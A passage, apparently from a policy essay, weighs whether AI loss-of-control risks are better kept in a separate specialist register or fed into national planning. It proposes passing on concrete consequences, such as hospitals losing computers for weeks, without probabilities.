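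The remaining option is to keep loss of control in a separate AI register, as the government does now. Specialists can then use methods that suit the subject, cover many scenarios and update them whenever a new model changes their assessment, without having to place AI on a scale designed for floods and train crashes. Willis and colleagues' doubts about ranking very different hazards by probability support this arrangement, as does Lohn's argument that officials can use other tools for handling uncertainty instead of always asking for a probability.

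Keeping AI risks in a separate register disadvantages everyone outside the specialist team. A scenario recorded only there doesn't affect the national planning assumptions unless somebody passes it on. Ministers also can't easily compare a flood barrier with an AI response team if the two risks appear in different documents, written by different people in different terms.

A separate register could overcome much of this if its owners sent national planners the consequences without the probabilities. The planners would need to know, for example, how many hospitals might lose their computers at once, for how long, and whether the usual suppliers could still help. They could compare those figures with the ones they already use for cyber attacks and IT failures. If the AI scenario required nothing new, they could leave their plans alone. If it required hospitals to manage without computers for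 two weeks instead of three days, they would have a specific gap to cost, even if experts still disagreed about the likelihood.
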